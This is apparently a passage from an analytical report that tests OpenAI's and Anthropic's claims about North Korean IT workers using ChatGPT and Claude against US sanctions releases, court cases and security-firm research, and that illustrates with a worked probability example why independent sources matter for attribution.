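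Some of the supporting claims are tentative too. The Treasury Department's March 2026 release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, says that one man "likely" lets a sanctioned North Korean use his identity to open bank accounts. It also says that the $2.5 million included earnings of Amnokgang's workers, but not how much of it they earned.

On 28 October 2026 the Treasury Department sanctioned ten people and one entity. Two of the ten are Russians accused of moving money. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that Vitold Obertas converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and handled at least $1.25 million in other currency transactions, and that Ilya Boykov converted the equivalent of $3.5 million in support of a company, Alis. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian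 nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) gives matching figures and adds that Obertas acted for Amnokgang and that Alis has links to Chinyong. The action thus extended the Treasury's earlier sanctions against two networks.

If all six workers started in January 2025 and continued until the announcement, the $750,000 comes to about $5,700 a month each, which is within the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's estimate of $3,500 to $10,000. A later start would raise the monthly figure.

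The releases of July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026 do not mention AI, though the July and March ones refer readers to the FBI's January 2025 advisory for the workers' tactics. The October 2026 release mentions AI, but press accounts differ on what it alleges. In Newsroom America's account, the sanctioned networks used "emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence tools" to generate and transfer money, which could describe job applications, coding or laundering. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports the more specific allegation that the First Financial and Technical Development Center helped workers use AI as they tried to get hired at US companies.

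If Greig's version is right, the Treasury has linked a named North Korean organisation to AI-assisted job fraud. But Greig also gives $3.5 million as Obertas's total, while the other two accounts give that figure only for Boykov, so the article may not match the release in every detail. Neither version names an AI product or describes the evidence.

### From seized laptops to a North Korean organisation

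The Massachusetts case announced in June 2025 shows how far public evidence can lead from a laptop in an American home towards the organisation that employs the worker. It began with the searches of October 2024, when agents seized laptops and remote-access devices, along with four web domains belonging to shell companies that two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, had set up.

The shell companies made the workers look like staff of legitimate American businesses. Employers paid money into the companies' bank accounts, and much of it then went to people overseas. The two men and four other US facilitators kept at least $696,000 of more than $5 million, or roughly 14 per cent. Together, the laptops, websites and payments are strong evidence that someone abroad was doing the jobs under false American identities.

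There is less evidence about who those people were. According to prosecutors, Kejia Wang communicated with the workers and traveled to Shenyang and Dandong, in China, in 2023 to meet them and other conspirators. CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme to fund weapons program* published a court-file photograph of people the Justice Department identifies as North Korean workers. The indictment charges one American, six Chinese nationals and two Taiwanese nationals, but no North Koreans. Kejia Wang was charged separately.

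Kejia Wang agreed to plead guilty, and a facilitator who has met the workers in person can say more about them than one who only received their laptops. The Justice Department announced prison sentences for both men in *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Kejia Wang received 108 months and Zhenxing Wang 92, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The convictions establish the two men's part in the fraud but not which North Korean body employed the workers, and the department did not name one in its June 2025 account of the case.

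The Treasury has designated two organisations that may be behind the Massachusetts case, the Mangyongdae company and Chinyong. Mangyongdae fits the case well. It ran delegations from Shenyang and Dandong, the two cities Kejia Wang visited, and used Chinese nationals as banking intermediaries. But Chinyong's front company also has Shenyang in its name, and other North Korean teams may work in either city. The AI companies rely on this kind of behavioural and geographical match, but it is not enough to choose between the two organisations.

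A payment from the shell companies' accounts to one organisation's representative, or a message in which a team leader reports earnings to that organisation, could settle the matter. Investigators may have such records. The Treasury has named organisations but has not published the documents behind its findings. In the Massachusetts case, the Justice Department published many details about the laptops and the money but did not name an organisation.

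## How far the government record confirms the companies' claims

US agencies have confirmed most of what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about how the scheme works. The agencies have published much less about the workers' use of AI, and nothing that identifies a banned ChatGPT or Claude account. The table rates the companies' main claims against official evidence. "Confirmed" means that official evidence shows the practice is part of the scheme, not that it links the practice to the banned accounts. "Untested" means that no published official evidence confirms or refutes the claim.

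| Claim | Made by | Rating | Official evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers apply under false personas | Both | Confirmed | Guilty pleas over lent and stolen identities |
| They recruit people to host laptops | OpenAI | Confirmed | Guilty pleas and seized machines |
| They use AI in interviews | Both | Partly confirmed | An FBI warning about AI and face-swapping, but not about text answers |
| They use AI in daily work | Both | Untested | The FBI says facilitators help to buy AI models, but not what for |
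| They hold jobs at Fortune 500 companies | Anthropic, citing public reporting | Partly confirmed | An indictment alleges "many" such employers; none is linked to a Claude user |
| They cannot do the work without AI | Anthropic | In tension | The joint alert of July 2026 describes skilled workers |
| North Korea's scheme controlled the banned accounts | Anthropic firmly, OpenAI tentatively | Untested | None that identifies an account |

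### Personas, laptops and interviews

The companies' and the government's evidence agrees most closely on laptop hosts. The recruitment post that OpenAI made public in February 2025 was apparently meant to draw Americans into helping the scheme unknowingly. The FBI wrote in October 2026 that workers post fake openings on job boards, often for simple gigs such as hosting laptops at home or attending an interview for someone else. Agents had recovered laptops from facilitators in October 2024, four months before OpenAI's first report on IT workers, so they did not learn of the practice from that report.

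False personas are just as well established, but AI's role in writing them is less certain. In January 2025 the FBI still advised employers to check CVs for typos and unusual wording, which a chatbot would probably have removed. The July 2026 *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* warns about language models, which suggests that officials now take AI-written applications seriously.

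The FBI's January 2025 warning about disguise on video confirms that workers use AI in interviews, but not that they use it for the text answers OpenAI described or the live help with coding tests Anthropic described. An applicant could use face-swapping software and a chatbot at once, but evidence of face-swapping does not show that the applicant also used a chatbot.

### What other researchers found about AI use

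Security firms have supplied some of the evidence missing from the government record. In some of the most useful work, they start with people already known to be North Korean agents and examine which AI tools those people use. OpenAI had to reason in the opposite direction, from ChatGPT activity to a suspected North Korean user.

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, took the first approach. It studied online services used by people whom US authorities and others had identified as North Korean agents, according to The Record's *North Korean IT workers seen using AI tools to scam firms*. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) reports that these services include AI chatbots, CV-screening tools and software that gathers the messages of many personas in one place. Okta could not see what the users did after logging in, so it presented the likely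 uses as hypotheses. Its research is good evidence that people in the scheme use AI services, but it cannot confirm what they asked a chatbot.

CrowdStrike described the work in more detail. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, reported that the firm was investigating about one incident a day and had found that the workers infiltrated more than 320 companies in a year. CrowdStrike found that the workers used AI to forge identities, build tools for tracking applications, answer interview questions and pass coding tests. Once hired, they used chatbots to write emails and workplace messages. These findings cover most of what OpenAI and Anthropic described. However, CrowdStrike published them after both of OpenAI's reports on IT workers, so some of the overlap may come from CrowdStrike having read those reports.

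CrowdStrike's investigators saw workers search for face-swapping applications and pay for deepfake services, but the firm called the workers' use of real-time deepfakes in interviews only "very likely".

Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) reports that the company had observed North Korean IT workers using AI since 2024. Google's study of generative AI misuse, which OpenAI cited in February, describes North Korean users asking Gemini to draft cover letters and research jobs. This finding is especially relevant because Google, like OpenAI, could see activity on its own AI service.

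The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team went further than the FBI by naming ChatGPT. Its October 2025 report describes a campaign called Wagemole, in which North Koreans use generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT" to create fake identities and apply for remote jobs. The team cites research that the security firm Palo Alto Networks published in November 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's first IT worker case. The United States belongs to the team, so the report comes closer to officially confirming ChatGPT's role than any FBI advisory does.

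The evidence the team describes is less specific than the claim. Files exposed on a GitHub account included CVs, self-introduction scripts and sample answers to interview questions. These show careful preparation, but people wrote such files before ChatGPT existed. The team also listed two websites that generate faces of nonexistent people, and Security Alliance observed workers using AI to alter their photographs. These findings concern image tools, so they do little to confirm that the workers used ChatGPT or Claude.

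The number of applications workers send helps explain why they would want a chatbot. The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation from August 2026 that followed one operation for a year. The workers sent 1,000 applications and received nine offers. At that rate, a tool that drafts applications quickly is useful even if it doesn't make them more persuasive.

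### Can the workers do the job without AI?

Anthropic's claim of "complete dependency" on AI fits the official evidence least well. The Justice Department alleges that Kim Kwang Jin, one of four North Koreans charged in Georgia, joined an Atlanta blockchain company in about December 2020. In March 2022 he allegedly stole about $740,000 in cryptocurrency by changing the source code of two smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. If the allegations are true, he had kept a technical job for more than a year and could alter specialised code eight months before ChatGPT came out.

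However, the case does not refute Anthropic's claim that earlier workers were highly trained and that AI had since allowed less skilled people to do the job. The theft took place in 2022, so it fits the first part of the claim but is too early to test the second.

In later cases, the workers may have had a chatbot's help. According to the monitoring team, IT workers apparently put malicious code into the smart contracts of Munchables, a blockchain game, in March 2024 and took $62.5 million in cryptocurrency. They cashed out only $6,220 before returning the funds. The team judged them better at developing smart contracts than at laundering money, but its account does not establish how much of the code they wrote without help.

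A team that worked both before and after ChatGPT's release is more informative. Chonsurim, a front company for North Korea's defence ministry, directed a group of workers in Laos. According to the monitoring team, its developers worked for one American software company for eight years, until November 2024, and about six of those years were before ChatGPT's release. The members rotated, so different people may have done the work at different times, but experienced workers trained newcomers in technical skills and English before leaving. Not all of them were capable, and one lost a freelance job soon after starting in October 2021 because he missed project milestones.

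The joint alert is also in some tension with Anthropic's claim. Eleven months after Anthropic's report, the participating governments wrote that the workers "often possess high-level skills". They gave no evidence for this, and many workers could lack such skills even if it is true.

Anthropic inferred the workers' dependence on AI from what users asked Claude, and skilled workers who never asked basic questions would be harder to notice. Hired freelancers may have asked some of the basic questions. In the same report, Anthropic described an unrelated ransomware seller in Britain as having a "seemingly complete dependency on AI", which suggests that Anthropic drew this conclusion from a general style of prompting. CrowdStrike's findings support the narrower claim that the workers use AI to sound fluent in English and to hold several jobs at once.

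### Who learned what from whom

The claim about Fortune 500 companies shows how one source can look like several. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced the Massachusetts indictment, which alleges that the workers' employers included "many Fortune 500 companies". In early August, Gerut wrote that court records showed hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired such workers. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that operators were keeping jobs at Fortune 500 companies "according to public reporting".

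If Anthropic's source was the indictment or coverage of it, treating the indictment as confirmation would count the same evidence twice. The claim has other support. Gerut reports that Nike submitted a victim impact statement in the case of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm and helped workers get 309 jobs. But this evidence does not connect any of the jobs to a Claude account.

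Circular reporting is a bigger problem for the companies' conclusion about who the users were than for their observations of what the users did. OpenAI observed the behaviour directly, but it relied on Microsoft and Google to connect that behaviour with North Korea, and it linked to a January 2025 indictment from the Justice Department (2025). If officials now agree that such behaviour is typical of the scheme, they are partly repeating their own earlier description.

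Anthropic relied on public reporting to find its first accounts. It also cited the FBI for the scheme's revenue, so the FBI's figure cannot independently confirm that claim.

Companies also share information with the government, so the official warnings about language models in 2026 may draw partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic reported. CrowdStrike helped law enforcement in the October 2026 operation. Adam Meyers, who leads its work against hostile groups, told Otto that CrowdStrike and the FBI were together "dismantling the infrastructure" behind the scheme.

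Government evidence may not be independent of the companies' reports, whether it came before or after them, because whoever published second could have copied the other. The FBI's statement about buying AI models dates from May 2024, so it cannot have come from OpenAI's 2025 reports, but OpenAI could have read it before writing them. The FBI (2025) repeated the statement without adding new evidence.

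When and how the evidence was collected matters more than the publication date. A worker's screen recording would be a particularly good test if agents seized it before a company published its report and it showed a detail that was not yet public.

Two of the tools in OpenAI's June 2025 report, OBS Studio and vdo.ninja, also appear in a passage about software on work devices in the FBI's October 2026 advisory. The users OpenAI banned had also researched HDMI capture loops, and CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that since May North Korean IT workers had been making video capture cards appear to be webcams. OpenAI cannot inspect employers' laptops, so the FBI and CrowdStrike probably had evidence of their own. These matches support OpenAI's description of the methods, unless all three were following earlier research on the same tools. They do not show that the banned users were North Korean.

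### How much a second source adds

An example with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 suspicious accounts, 200 of which belong to the North Korean scheme. Before the company considers further evidence, each account has a 20 per cent chance of belonging to the scheme. This probability is called the prior.

The company then looks for a pattern of behaviour that appears in 60 per cent of the North Korean accounts and 10 per cent of the others, which makes it six times as common among the North Korean accounts. The pattern matches 120 North Korean accounts and 80 others, so an account that fits it now has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the scheme.

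Next, investigators supply an independent clue that is ten times likelier for a North Korean account. It fits half of the 120 North Korean accounts and one in twenty of the 80 others, which leaves 60 and 4. The probability rises to about 94 per cent. The same calculation is quicker in odds:

| Evidence | Odds that the account is North Korean | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Behavioural match, six times likelier | 6 to 4 | 60% |
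| Independent clue, ten times likelier | 60 to 4 | About 94% |
| Clue copied from the behavioural match | Still 6 to 4 | 60% |

If an advisory only repeated the company's description of the pattern, it would fit the same 200 accounts, and the probability would stay at 60 per cent. The FBI's name would make the claim look stronger without adding any evidence about the accounts.

### False positives and unpublished evidence

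The main doubt about the companies' attributions is how distinctive the behaviour is of North Korean workers. Other job fraudsters also invent work histories, hide their locations and seek help in interviews. If the pattern in the example appeared in 30 per cent of the other accounts instead of 10, it would match 240 of them as well as the 120 North Korean ones, and a matching account would have only a one in three chance of being North Korean.

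Hired contractors make attribution harder. The FBI wrote that employers may struggle to discern North Korean involvement when third parties do the work, and AI companies face the same difficulty. A freelancer in Nigeria who fills in applications for a North Korean team may type much the same prompts for another client. An AI company would be right to attribute only the North Korean team's work to the scheme, even if both jobs came through the same account.

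Evidence of organisation only partly supports the attributions to North Korea, because a commercial fraud ring could be organised in a similar way. Flare found a tiered structure of recruiters, facilitators, IT workers and collaborators, which resembles the core operators and contractors that OpenAI described. Security Alliance was unsure whether recruiters form a separate group or are IT workers with a second task. The FBI's conclusion about North Korea's unique role is stronger evidence when the network is large, but OpenAI did not say how large the network it described was.

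The companies can reply that they hold unpublished indicators. This is plausible, since they can see sign-up and connection data, and publishing it could help users avoid detection. Anthropic's Contagious Interview case shows that Anthropic sometimes has such evidence. The reply is weaker for OpenAI, which called the link only "potential". It had little reason to do so if it had strong technical evidence, which could link an account to the scheme even without revealing the user's nationality.

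Unpublished indicators can also mislead. Anthropic lists "Famous Chollima" as a name for the hackers behind Contagious Interview, while CrowdStrike uses it for the IT workers. If a partner shared an IP address under that name, the recipient would need to know which activity it came from. The two groups may overlap. The monitoring team reported that one IT worker, Choe Il-kuk, may be connected to both Contagious Interview and Wagemole. But 38 North criticised the team for treating IT workers as an extension of North Korea's hackers, because the two can differ in purpose, organisation and finances.

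Rid and Buchanan argued that publishing more detail makes an attribution more credible and lets outsiders improve it. Anthropic's IT worker case does poorly by this standard because it offers simulated prompts and no technical indicators. 38 North complained that readers of the monitoring team's report had to piece together separate case studies. Readers of the AI companies' reports have even less evidence, since the monitoring team at least named workers and front companies.

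The companies could publish more without exposing their users. Each could state how many of its banned accounts matched a technical indicator, how many it identified from behaviour alone, and whether any of the accounts used one of the eleven Gmail addresses that the Justice Department released in October 2026. A match would be strong evidence for that account's attribution, unless investigators got the address from the company.
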